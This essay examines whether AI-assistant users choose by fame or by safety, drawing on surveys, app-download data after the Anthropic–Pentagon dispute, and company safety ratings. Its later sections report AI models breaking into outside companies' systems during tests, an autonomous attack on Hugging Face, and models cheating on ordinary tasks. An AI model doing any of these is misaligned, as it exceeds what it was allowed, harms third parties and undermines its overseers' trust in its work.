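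Zou estimated that people would pay $11.20 a month to avoid human review, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep conversations out of training. People cared more when they imagined a sensitive task. Avoiding human review was worth $9.45 for tasks that weren't sensitive and $15.24 for highly sensitive ones. Price was still the reason people gave most often for their choice, in 38 per cent of cases.

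These results are evidence that people don't neglect privacy, because clear statements about it changed which plans they chose. But the plans had no brand names, so nobody had to give up a familiar assistant to get more privacy, and nobody spent real money. Only 18 per cent of participants had ever paid for a plan because it protected their privacy better. None of the features concerned harmful answers, so the experiment didn't test whether people would pay for an assistant that gave fewer of them.

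Outside the experiment, most people don't have this information. More than 80 per cent of participants said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but about 60 per cent didn't know whether their own assistant trained on them. They could have read the company's privacy policy. Participants valued keeping their conversations out of training at about 36 dollars a year, which would justify more than an hour and a half of reading for someone who values her time at 20 dollars an hour. Perhaps people overstated what they would pay, or assumed every assistant has the same policy.

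People who knew the policy used more privacy tools, such as temporary chats and deleting their history. The difference was 0.34 tools, twice the difference associated with one more point of concern on a five-point scale. Zou concludes that people fail to protect themselves mainly because they lack information. That may be right, but using the tools could also be how some people learn the policy, since someone who opens the settings to delete her history may learn about training while she is there.

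A person who doesn't know the training policy can't have chosen her assistant because of it. She may have assumed that a famous company would handle her conversations well, or she may never have thought about it. Zou's figures don't distinguish between the two.

### Different reasons for different assistants

Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, asked people to rate nine reasons for starting to use each of their assistants, from 1 to 5. They recruited participants in late 2025, mainly through technology groups on Reddit and professional networks. The participants were a convenience sample of enthusiasts, and about 80 per cent used an assistant daily. The survey drew 388 responses, but the comparisons between assistants use a later wave of 237.

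The top reason was different for each assistant. ChatGPT's users rated its design highest (4.06), while DeepSeek's users rated recommendations from other people highest (4.02). Claude's users gave their top rating to how well it suited their work (3.84), just ahead of the quality of its answers (3.80), and Grok's users gave theirs to its policy on what it would and wouldn't say (3.69). Only 45 people rated Claude, 41 DeepSeek and 26 Grok, so the order of the reasons within each of these groups could easily be due to chance.

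The nine reasons didn't include being well known or being a default, so the results don't contradict what Which? heard from ChatGPT's users. The closest option was recommendations, but these differ from being well known because a friend who recommends DeepSeek may have used it and be able to say what it does well.

Of 170 people who gave complete answers, 82 per cent used two or more assistants and 53 per cent three or more. Ordinary users seem to rely on fewer. In the Which? survey, 37 per cent of ChatGPT users searched with no other AI tool. Four in five of Zou's participants had tried a second assistant, but only about 43 per cent used different main assistants for different tasks.

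The survey also suggests that fame may have had its greatest effect when people chose their first assistant. Of 139 people who rated ChatGPT, 100 said it was the first AI assistant they had used. Those 100 gave it an average satisfaction score of 4.16 out of 5, while those who came to it from another assistant gave it 2.82. Awan and colleagues suggest that people judge later assistants against the first one they get used to. People who started with another assistant and were happy with it may also have had less reason to like ChatGPT. If most people begin with the best-known assistant and grow attached to it, its early fame can keep them using it long after they have heard of the others.

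### Whether anyone offered safety as a reason

Awan and colleagues didn't include safety or privacy among the nine reasons they listed, so participants couldn't choose either. The closest reason was content policy, but a high rating for it may have meant that someone wanted fewer safeguards, since the researchers think Grok attracted people who found other assistants too restrictive. Participants could also describe their biggest frustration in their own words. Of the 170 answers, 38 were about made-up information and 26 were about refusals and filters. Privacy was not among the ten most common complaints.

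Which? doesn't mention safety or privacy in its discussion of people's reasons for choosing an assistant. Either few people chose those reasons or they weren't given the option. Only the first would suggest that safety and privacy rarely influence people's choices.

Pew Research Center asked the half of the population who don't use chatbots why they don't, but it didn't ask users why they had chosen theirs. In Pew's *Why don't people use chatbots?* (2026), 54 per cent of non-users said concern about their personal information was a major reason, and 45 per cent said they didn't trust chatbots to be accurate. Some of the people who care most about safety may therefore have avoided assistants altogether, and a survey of users would miss them.

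Concern about safety may also have more effect on whether people use AI than on which assistant they pick. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Americans and AI 2026* that about six in ten adults had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Someone who thinks all the providers are equally careless has no reason to choose between them on safety, however much she cares about it.

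The AI company Inflection did ask about something close to safety, which was a company's ethics. It surveyed 1,000 Americans who had used a chatbot in the previous week, also through Prolific. The questionnaire included an invented chatbot called Afitoto to catch careless answers, and the company removed the three people who claimed to use it (Kaye, 2026, *Who's Actually Using Chatbots in 2026?*). Kaye's *Five kinds of AI assistant chatbot users, and the emerging chatbot roles* reports that participants rated how much ethics and other considerations influenced their choice. Quality, cost and the convenience of having one tool for everything were rated the strongest influences.

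Kaye gives no overall figure for ethics, but sorts participants into five groups by their answers. One group, 24 per cent of participants, rated ethics highly, but rated everything else highly too. They may be demanding customers, or they may just agree with most survey items. Another 20 per cent cared about what a chatbot could do and were indifferent to the company's ethics. A group of 23 per cent used whatever free tool was readily available and barely thought about the choice, which seems like neglect. Ethics is also broader than safety, since a person might object to a company's politics or its treatment of artists.

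| Survey | Could people give safety as a reason for choosing an assistant? |
|---|---|
| Which? | Its discussion of reasons mentions neither safety nor privacy |
| Zou | The choice experiment covered privacy, but not harmful answers |
| Awan and colleagues | No; content policy was the nearest option |
| Pew Research Center | It asked only non-users for reasons, and offered them privacy and accuracy |
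| DRCF | It asked about concerns with AI tools, but not why people chose a particular one |
| Kaye | Company ethics was an option, with no overall figure |

These surveys don't ask about safety, so they can't distinguish people who assume ChatGPT is safe because everyone uses it from people who have never thought about safety. Both could say they chose it because it was well known. Adding "safety" to the list of reasons would help only a little, since people who took safety for granted might not tick it, and people who had never thought about it might tick it because it sounds sensible.

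*Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* (2026) reports on interviews with 21 people. For 14 of them, popularity was the main influence on which tools they started using. Twelve mentioned how well a tool suited their needs, and seven mentioned price.

One participant pointed to the size of tools like ChatGPT and reasoned that if something went wrong for one user, "everybody else will have a problem, too." This sounds like an inference from popularity to safety, and the speaker may have meant that someone would notice a fault in such a popular tool and get it fixed. But the remark could also mean that a problem is less worrying when millions of people share it, which doesn't require believing that the tool is safer. The interviews were about security and privacy, so they may also have prompted people to connect popularity with safety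 when they hadn't done so while choosing a tool.

Others had thought about safety but found little information to judge it by. One had hesitated to use any of the tools because of privacy. Another would rather have chosen a company for its openness about matters such as encryption than for its fame, but said, "I don't see any of that with any of the AI currently."

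## Downloads and use after an AI company's conduct became news

Most of the people in these surveys had heard little about how providers behave. But for a few days at the end of February 2026, a dispute between the US Department of War (the Defense Department's new name) and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, put the conduct of two providers in the headlines. Companies that track apps recorded downloads and use afterward.

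### The dispute and the boycott

The department wanted its AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic's chief executive refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) ruled out two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. He wanted the department to keep using Claude for intelligence analysis and planning operations.

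The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's products within six months, and the defence secretary said he would label the company a supply-chain risk. The formal letter came on 4 March, but Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it did not affect the vast majority of customers.

Hours after the president's order, OpenAI announced its own deal. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines", two of which closely match Anthropic's, but the contract allows "all lawful purposes" and ties its limits largely to existing law and policy. OpenAI argued that it could enforce those limits better than Anthropic's earlier contract had, because the models would run only in the cloud, with OpenAI's safeguards and staff. According to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*, a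 US official said Anthropic had turned down the same compromise. On 2 March, OpenAI added wording against deliberately tracking Americans, including with data bought from commercial sources. xAI, which makes Grok, had already accepted the department's terms.

A campaign called QuitGPT was already urging people to leave ChatGPT before the Pentagon deal. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* traces it to political donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to the US immigration agency's use of an OpenAI model to screen job applicants. The deal brought the campaign far more attention. People posted instructions for deleting ChatGPT accounts and moving to Claude, and on 28 February Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store.

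The campaigners gave the filtering explanation for why people used ChatGPT. Euronews' *Cancel ChatGPT AI boycott surges after OpenAI Pentagon military deal* (2026) quotes their website: "People think ChatGPT is the only chatbot in the game." The campaign recommended Claude and Gemini, as well as little-known assistants such as Confer and Lumo.

It is hard to tell how many people joined the boycott. The Business Standard's *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal* gives a total of 2.5 million, which would be about 0.3 per cent of ChatGPT's 900 million users, but the campaign's count mixed pledges, social media shares and data on app use. A commenter on *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* noticed that the website had several boxes to tick, only one of them for cancelling a subscription, and seemed to count anyone who ticked any box.

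### What a rise of 295 per cent means

The most widely repeated figure, from the app-tracking company Sensor Tower, is that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 per cent in one day (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*). Lee's other estimates suggest a much smaller reaction.

| Sensor Tower's estimate | Change | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT uninstalls, US, 28 February | +295% | Day before |
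| ChatGPT uninstalls per day, US, 28 February to 3 March | +200% | Previous 30 days |
| Claude downloads, US, 27 February | +37% | Day before |
| Claude downloads, US, 28 February | +51% | Day before |
| ChatGPT downloads, US, 28 February | −13% | Day before |
| ChatGPT daily users, US, 28 February | −13% | Day before |
| ChatGPT daily users, US | −2% | Previous week |
| ChatGPT daily users, worldwide, 2 March | +3% | Day before |

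A 295 per cent rise in uninstalls means nearly four times as many as the day before, but it can still be a small loss because very few users uninstall an app on a normal day. Suppose an app has 10 million users and 10,000 of them remove it each day. A 295 per cent rise brings that to 39,500, or 0.4 per cent of users. If uninstalls run at three times the normal level for four days, the app loses an extra 80,000 people, or 0.8 per cent. These figures are hypothetical because Lee doesn't give the actual number of uninstalls.

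Claude's downloads slightly more than doubled in two days, but from a low base. Lee put ChatGPT's mobile audience at 60 times Claude's. At that ratio, if Claude doubled its audience entirely with people who had left ChatGPT, ChatGPT would lose only 1.7 per cent of its users, and Claude's share of the two apps' combined audience would rise from 1.6 to 3.3 per cent.

The ratio depends heavily on the measure, though. Apptopia, another tracking company, estimated that ChatGPT's app had only about ten times as many daily US users as Claude's in February. If Claude had doubled its daily users by taking them all from ChatGPT, ChatGPT would have lost about a tenth of its own, and it clearly didn't lose that many in a week.

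The 13 per cent fall in ChatGPT's daily users may also overstate the change in use. It compares a Saturday with a Friday, and people probably use assistants less when they aren't at work, so the weekly comparison is a better guide. ChatGPT's downloads had risen 14 per cent on the Friday, so even after falling on Saturday and Sunday they were only about 6 per cent below Thursday's level.

First place in the App Store is even weaker evidence of how many people use an app, because the chart is based on recent downloads and people who already have ChatGPT have no reason to download it again. The Pew Research Center survey, from the week before the dispute, found about seven times as many ChatGPT users as Claude users, so Claude had many more potential new users.

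The trackers disagree on when Claude overtook ChatGPT in daily US downloads. Invezz's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash* (2026) reports that the tracking company Appfigures dated the change to 28 February, with Claude's downloads up 88 per cent that day rather than 51. Lee dated it to 2 March. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), the March edition of a monthly report, shows ChatGPT still ahead on both 28 February and 1 March. These companies estimate downloads rather than count them, so small differences between their figures mean little.

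### Claude was already rising

Claude ranked 124th in the App Store on 28 January, a month before the dispute. It had climbed to 42nd by the time Anthropic released its Super Bowl advertisements, which mocked OpenAI's plan to put advertising in ChatGPT. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, reports that Claude then stayed in the top ten, but Lee's figures imply that it was outside the top 20 on 22 February. The dispute may therefore have lifted it to first place from within the top ten or from below 20th.

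People were already taking up Claude before the advertisements. PYMNTS's *AI Becomes a Daily Habit* (2026) found in its January figures that the number of people using it for personal tasks had grown 22 per cent in a month. Anthropic had also recently released a memory import feature, which lets people bring over what another assistant has learned about them and so makes switching easier, whatever their reason.

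Apptopia concluded that Claude's success was "largely a case of product advancement and app install campaigns". The monthly figures partly support this view. Claude's share of Americans' daily use of the main assistant apps grew about two and a half times in February, which was nearly over by the time of Amodei's refusal, and by about the same multiple in March. But growth usually slows as an app gets bigger, and the effect of the Super Bowl should have been fading by March, so sustaining that pace may have required a new cause.

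Other details also suggest that the dispute affected people's choices. One-star reviews of ChatGPT rose 775 per cent on the day after OpenAI's deal, which neither Claude's advertising nor its memory feature would explain. Claude also reached first place among free iPhone apps in six other countries, including Germany and Canada, where the Super Bowl advertisements probably had less influence. The dispute very likely caused most of the jump in uninstalls and angry reviews, and some of the jump in Claude's downloads. It is much harder to say how much it contributed to Claude's growth over the following months.

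### What lasted

Apptopia's estimates show how Americans' use of assistant apps changed. Each figure is a share of daily users across the seven largest apps.

| 2026 | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 45.3% | about 25% | 1.5% |
| February | 42% | 25% | nearly 4% |
| March | 38.7% | about 25% | 10% |
| April | 38.1% | about 25% | 13.1% |

ChatGPT lost a little over three points in March, about as much as in February. The decline also began long before the dispute. Nolan (2026), in *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*, reported that its share of app use had fallen from 69.1 to 45.3 per cent in the year to January. March doesn't stand out from the months before it, as it should if the boycott had driven large numbers of people away for good.

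An app can lose market share while gaining users. Apptopia estimated that the US market grew 5 per cent in March, which suggests that ChatGPT had only about 3 per cent fewer daily users there than in February. Worldwide, ChatGPT kept growing. According to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026), ChatGPT's share of people using assistants on apps and the web fell below half for the first time in March, yet in May it became the fastest app ever to reach a billion monthly users.

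Claude's gain lasted much longer than a weekend of protest. Apptopia put its share at roughly 17 per cent in May. But most of its new users don't seem to have abandoned ChatGPT. The proportion of Claude's US app users who also used ChatGPT rose from 58.3 per cent in January to 65.8 per cent in May, and it should have fallen if most of the newcomers had deleted ChatGPT. Claude had grown so much that the remaining third could still include many boycotters, but most people had added Claude to what they already used.

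This was unusual behaviour, since Apptopia found in its July report that 86 per cent of people used only one chatbot. ChatGPT's share rose in June for the first time in eleven months, although its number of users fell slightly.

The polling company YouGov found a different pattern. For *U.S. AI brand rankings 2026* (2026), it asked American adults who had used generative AI in the past month which tool they liked or preferred using most. Between February and July, Gemini gained 6.8 points, Copilot 3.0 and Claude only 0.8, while ChatGPT lost 5.9. February is a good baseline because the deal came on its last weekend. On these figures, most of the people who stopped preferring ChatGPT moved to companies that had little to do with the dispute.

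This is partly because YouGov counts one favourite per person. Someone who installs Claude but still likes ChatGPT best adds to Claude's daily users but doesn't change its survey score. Many people also use assistants outside the apps that Apptopia tracks. Copilot gained in YouGov's survey while its consumer app lost 84 per cent of its daily US users between March and July, presumably because people were using it at work or on their computers. Claude's growth may have come mostly from keen users, while YouGov's sample includes people who use AI once a month. Only 59.3 per cent of that sample had heard of Claude, compared with 94.3 per cent for ChatGPT.

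In Britain, YouGov's *UK AI brand rankings 2026* (2026) reports that Claude fell 4.4 points between March and July and ChatGPT fell 5.0, while Gemini gained 4.4 during a large advertising campaign. The March sample may have had little more than a hundred people, which would give a share of around 9 per cent a margin of error of five or six points, so Claude's fall could easily be chance. It could also be the end of a brief surge, because the comparison starts in the month after the dispute.

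### What users were responding to

The dispute was about what an army may do with a model. A company's position on that is a public stance, not part of its safety record. People didn't learn from the dispute how often Claude or ChatGPT gives dangerous advice about medicines, or who can read their conversations. Amodei argued that AI was too unreliable to control weapons by itself, but he meant all the leading systems, including his own. The woman with the blood pressure tablets had no more reason than before to think that one assistant would give her better answers.

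Even the difference between the two companies' stances was hard to judge. Both said they opposed mass surveillance of Americans and the use of their models to direct autonomous weapons. Whether OpenAI's contract prevented either depended on how the government read existing law and on safeguards that outsiders couldn't inspect. Most people probably relied on a much simpler cue, that one company had refused the government and the other had made a deal with it.

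That cue is more informative than a familiar name. In Lupia and McCubbins's model of advice, a speaker who gives something up shows that the outcome matters to him. Anthropic gave up a government contract and risked losing more business, which is some evidence that it meant what it said about these two uses. A customer might reasonably infer from this conduct that the company takes care in other areas too, but download figures can't show whether anyone did.

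*Pathways to AGI* (2026) takes the surge as a sign that Anthropic's mission may fit the market better than its critics had assumed. Some customers probably did reward the refusal, but others may have been reacting to party politics. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* notes that people cited Brockman's $25 million donation to a pro-Trump group as part of their reason for leaving ChatGPT. The president had also just attacked Anthropic as a "Radical Left AI company", which could have been enough to attract his opponents.

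The coverage also made Claude better known, which alone could have brought in people who had never considered it. Fame can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT was in the same headlines and its downloads fell. But nearly everyone already knew ChatGPT, so more publicity could do little to increase its downloads. Claude got good publicity and a much wider audience in the same week, so we can't tell from the figures how much each contributed.

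Other assistants offer a rough comparison. Gemini had no part in the Pentagon talks that Sensor Tower describes, yet its US downloads rose 9 per cent over the same period, compared with a usual daily increase of 2 per cent. Perhaps some people wanted to leave ChatGPT and didn't much mind which assistant they used instead. Grok is a more useful comparison because xAI had accepted the same terms as OpenAI with much less publicity. Anyone who objected to the terms themselves should have avoided Grok too. Its US downloads fell 13 per cent in March, but Copilot's fell 17 per cent without any comparable controversy, so Grok's fall may have had nothing to do with the Pentagon.

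A better test would need a company that took a similar stand without making the news, or one that became equally famous for something unrelated to its conduct. DeepSeek is close to the second case.

### DeepSeek's rise

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a free assistant that could work through problems step by step. Its app reached first place in the US App Store on 27 January, amid heavy coverage of how cheaply the company had built its models. Two days later, the security company Wiz reported that DeepSeek had left a database containing users' chat histories open on the internet. At the end of the week, researchers at Cisco reported that the model had failed to block any of the 50 harmful requests they tried.

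Unlike the Pentagon dispute, these findings were about the product's safety, but they came out after DeepSeek had become the most downloaded app. The people who had downloaded it by then couldn't have considered them and had little other safety information. The episode shows that an assistant can become very popular before anyone outside the company has published much about its safety. It doesn't show that users would have ignored the findings if they had seen them first.

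DeepSeek later lost users in the United States. Apptopia estimated that its app had 179,000 daily US users in September 2025 and 114,000 in March 2026, about 1 per cent of the total. The safety findings and worries about sending data to China may have contributed, but so may the end of the publicity and the arrival of better free rivals. Another Chinese assistant, Kimi, briefly overtook DeepSeek and Grok in daily US downloads in the summer of 2026 and then fell back, so an assistant can rise and fall quickly without a safety scandal.

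DeepSeek still had many users worldwide a year after the findings. According to Sensor Tower, it was one of three apps that together accounted for nearly 90 per cent of the time people spent in assistant apps in early 2026. Much of DeepSeek's use was probably in China, where OpenAI and Google don't offer their assistants, so many of its users weren't choosing between DeepSeek and ChatGPT.

### After the incidents of summer and autumn 2026

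News more directly about safety came on 30 July 2026, when Anthropic began disclosing that Claude models had broken into outside companies' systems during security tests. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents over the next two months, and OpenAI disclosed a series of its own.

Apptopia estimated that Claude's daily US app users fell 7.0 per cent in August. This does not look like a reaction to the disclosures, because the decline was only slightly faster than in July. August's figure was 12.4 per cent below the June peak, so Claude had already lost about 5.8 per cent in July, almost entirely before the first disclosure. Use of the other main apps was falling too. Excluding Copilot, use across the category fell 3.4 per cent in August, the third monthly fall in a row.

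Claude's share fell more sharply, from 16.6 to 14.4 per cent, but its loss of users explains only part of that. Losing 7.0 per cent of its users while the whole market lost 3.9 per cent would have reduced its share only to about 16.1 per cent. Apptopia may have changed which apps it counted, so the number of users is the more reliable measure.

Claude still did worse than most apps. Its downloads fell 10.9 per cent in August, while downloads across the top eight apps rose slightly. But Meta AI gained users that month and overtook Gemini as the second-largest assistant app in the country, although Meta had also had an incident. If people were choosing based on these disclosures, they treated the companies differently.

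Monthly totals could also hide a reaction that lasted a few days. The surge in ChatGPT uninstalls in February was obvious in daily figures but hardly visible in monthly ones, and the same could have happened with Claude in August.

The autumn figures are even weaker evidence of how the incidents affected use. In South Korea, 주's *국내 AI앱 1위는 챗GPT…추격하는 2위는* (2026) reported in late September that Claude was approaching 1.5 million monthly users and had come second in new installations for five months in a row. ZDNet Korea's *생성형 AI 앱 순위 공개* (2026) adds that 19 per cent more Koreans used AI apps in September than a year earlier, and that time spent in them rose 64 per cent. In early November, Sina's *全球AI App收入榜单来了，Claude用8%的用户收到21%的钱* (2026) put Claude's users worldwide at 8 per cent of ChatGPT's. None of this suggests a mass departure, but a yearly comparison would miss a modest loss in the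 weeks after a disclosure, and many users may never have heard about the incidents.

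## Whether better-known providers have better safety records

Even if few users paid attention to the incidents, choosing a famous name might have led them to a safer assistant. Whether it did depends on the recognition validity of fame, *a* in the earlier model. Two organisations have rated enough AI companies for a rough estimate of *a*.

### Two ratings

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, published the latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, such as bug bounties, privacy and whistleblowing policies, and sorted the headings into six domains. Seven outside experts in machine learning and governance then graded the companies in the domains they knew best, and each expert decided which headings mattered most. The institute averaged the experts' grades within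 each domain, and then averaged the domain grades.

Much of the index concerns how well companies have prepared for extreme risks. The domain closest to an ordinary buyer's concerns is "current harms", which covers safety tests of the models, user privacy, past incidents and military use. It counts for a sixth of the overall grade, and none of its headings is specifically about medical advice. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs. One of the graders said that even the current harms domain was "not a fully representative assessment of current harm."

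The institute relies mainly on what companies publish and can't verify most of it, so a careful company that publishes little may look like a careless one. Five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, and they took the top five places. Answering probably helped their scores, since it gave the graders more evidence and is itself one of the 37 headings, but these may also be the better companies. Another heading is whether the company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, which some people would consider a political position rather than a safety practice.

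An average can also hide something that matters a lot to a particular buyer. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, notes that Anthropic came first while facing questions about whether the US military had used its technology in a missile strike on a girls' school in Iran. The graders also criticised the company's military work, but still gave it the highest grade for current harms.

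The second rating comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how to manage AI risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the safety frameworks of 12 companies, which are published policies on how a company will identify and limit catastrophic risks. Two researchers scored the frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and two others reviewed the scores. The scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18.

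This rating measures what companies promise more than what they do. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which promised to share test results and then released Grok 4 without the usual document describing them. A company with good safety practices but a vague framework would score badly. The two ratings also overlap, because the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's criteria and evidence in one of its six domains, although its own experts do the grading. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations.

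### Counting the pairs

Zou's survey of American users shows how many had heard of each company's assistant. Seven of those companies appear in at least one rating.

| Company | Had heard of its assistant | Future of Life Institute | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 98.9% | C (2.28) | 33% |
| Google | 95.8% | C (2.01) | 20% |
| Anthropic | 79.4% | C+ (2.66) | 34% |
| Microsoft | 78.7% | not rated | 18% |
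| Meta | 77.4% | D+ (1.32) | 21% |
| xAI | 68.5% | F (0.65) | 16% |
| DeepSeek | 44.5% | F (0.47) | not rated |

Each rating covers six of the seven companies, which makes 15 pairs. On the Future of Life Institute's numerical scores, the better-known company scores higher in 13 pairs. In the other two, Anthropic scores higher than OpenAI and Google. On SaferAI's scores, the better-known company scores higher in 11 pairs. In the other four, Anthropic again scores higher than OpenAI and Google, and Meta scores higher than Google and Microsoft.

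Some of these wins are very narrow. OpenAI and Google have the same letter grade from the institute, as do xAI and DeepSeek. If those pairs count as ties, the better-known company wins 11 comparisons, loses two and ties two. In SaferAI's ratings, Anthropic and OpenAI are one point apart, as are Meta and Google, and counting those pairs as ties gives the same totals.

Recognition validity covers only pairs where a person knows one name and not the other, so the count of pairs only approximates it. Nearly everyone knows both ChatGPT and Gemini, so that pair hardly matters, but many people know ChatGPT and not DeepSeek. Weighting each pair by how often people know just one of the two names gives an *a* of about 0.76 on the institute's scores and 0.61 on SaferAI's, if hearing of one assistant has nothing to do with hearing of another. If everyone who knows a lesser name also knows all the more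 famous ones, the figures rise to about 0.90 and 0.73. The true figures are probably between these two sets of estimates.

So fame does seem to be some guide to safety, mostly because people who rely on it would avoid the two companies with failing grades. It is much less helpful for the choices people usually face. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were the main assistants of about 91 per cent of Zou's participants, and when their three companies are compared in pairs, the better-known one scores higher in only one of the three pairs in each rating.

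### Why the estimate is so rough

The fifteen pairs provide less evidence than fifteen independent pairs would, because they come from just six companies and each company appears in five of them. If Anthropic is left out, the better-known company has the higher grade from the institute in all ten remaining pairs, but if xAI and DeepSeek are left out instead, this is true of four of the remaining six.

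A good score could also occur by chance. Six companies can be ranked by safety in 720 ways, and 20 of those rankings match the order of fame in at least 13 pairs. If fame had nothing to do with safety, the chance of matching at least 13 pairs would be one in 36, and the chance of matching at least 11 would be about one in seven. SaferAI's result on its own is therefore weak evidence of any connection.

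The answer depends even more on what "better known" means. Claude, Copilot and Meta AI are within two points of each other in Zou's survey, but YouGov found that far fewer people had heard of Claude than of the other two. Buyers may also know the company better than the assistant. Google, Microsoft and Meta were household names long before most people had heard of OpenAI, so someone who trusts a familiar company might choose one of their assistants first.

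Awareness is also only a proxy for prominence on social media, since it measures whether people know a name, not how often they see it or what others say about it. Meta AI is well known partly because it comes with apps that people already use. Grok has its own social network, X, and its 68.5 per cent awareness may greatly understate its prominence there. The table shows how the counts change under different assumptions.

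| Order of prominence | Better-known company safer, Future of Life Institute | Better-known company safer, SaferAI |
|---|---|---|
| As in Zou's survey | 13 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Claude less well known than Copilot and Meta AI | 12 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Google, Microsoft and Meta ahead of OpenAI, then Anthropic | 10 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Grok the most talked about, others as in Zou's survey | 9 of 15 | 6 of 15 |

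Under the last two assumptions, choosing the better-known provider does worse than a coin toss on SaferAI's scores. These rankings by fame are guesses, but both are plausible, and a buyer who goes by fame won't know which kind of fame she is using.

The companies in the count aren't a random sample either. The Future of Life Institute also graded Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral, which Zou didn't ask about. If all three are less well known to Americans than DeepSeek, they add 18 pairs with the companies above, and the better-known company has the higher grade in 14 of them. But both organisations chose companies for reasons connected with size or ambition. The institute looked mainly for the most capable models, and SaferAI for companies that had promised a framework at a 2024 summit in Seoul and then published one. A small provider that runs a modest model very carefully would appear in neither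 set of ratings, so they can't show what people miss by never considering such a provider.

A company's grade also hides differences between its models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes tests of individual models, including how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6 per cent of runs and its Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent, though the reports on them are dated less than a week apart. A buyer who knows only the name Gemini can't tell which of Google's models she will get. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs. Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did worst.

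Gray Swan has a conflict of interest. It sells testing to the leading AI labs, and Zico Kolter is a co-founder and its chief scientist, according to its *Research-First AI Security*. Kolter also chairs OpenAI's safety committee (Not For Private Gain, 2026), and Fortune (2025) reported that he would sit on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. The results may still be right, and Gray Swan publishes its methods and a policy on independence. But it keeps the test questions private so that companies can't train on them, which also makes it harder for outsiders to repeat the tests.

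### A company that looks harder can look worse

Counting how often each company's models have caused trouble is simpler but can mislead, as the disclosures of 2026 show. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems. CNN (August 2026) reported that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express (September 2026) reported that Gemini had hacked three companies.

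Meta has the lowest number of the four and OpenAI by far the highest, but the numbers aren't comparable measures of safety. OpenAI's list covers many kinds of misbehaviour, whereas the others concern break-ins. The numbers also depend on what each company discloses, so a company that disclosed nothing would appear safer than all four. Nobody has adjusted any of them for how much each company tests or how many people use its models.

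Suppose one company has 20 incidents in a year, detects 80 per cent of them and publishes everything it finds, so the public sees 16. A second company has 60 incidents, detects 20 per cent of them and publishes half of those, so the public sees six. The second company has three times as many incidents but appears to have fewer than half as many, and it would appear to have none if it stopped monitoring its models.

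Outsiders sometimes find an incident first, which limits how much a company can hide. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced in July that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack. So OpenAI's long list doesn't only reflect candour. But a victim can't always tell whose model attacked it, and many harms, such as bad medical advice, leave no trace that anyone would investigate.

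Industry-wide totals have the same weakness. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) lists a record 362 reported AI incidents for 2025. More people were using AI and looking for incidents than ever, so the total doesn't show whether the average assistant became more dangerous.

The expert ratings tend to err in the opposite direction, because graders can give more credit to a company that publishes more. This could make fame look like a better guide to safety than it is, since large, famous companies can afford more staff to write reports. Stelling and colleagues limited their rating to safety frameworks partly for this reason. But the narrower method makes little difference. For the five companies in both ratings, the better-known company scores higher in eight of the ten pairs on the institute's rating and in seven on SaferAI's.

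The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before that summer and autumn's disclosures, so its grades don't reflect them. Its experts will have to decide how to treat the disclosures in the next edition. One heading covers a company's incidents and how it responded, and another covers whether it reports serious incidents to governments, so a single disclosure could raise a company's grade under one and lower it under the other.

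### Fame without safety

A company can also become famous for reasons unrelated to safety. DeepSeek became famous through the publicity around its launch, and the institute now gives it an F.

Leaderboards can also make a provider well known. On Arena, then called LMArena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a score near the top of the rankings. The score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version Meta released. Arena's operators said Meta should have made this clearer, and the released version later ranked much lower. Even a score for the released version would have shown only that people liked its answers. The Future of Life Institute uses the same leaderboard to help decide which companies to grade, so a high rank can also bring a company more attention from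 safety researchers.

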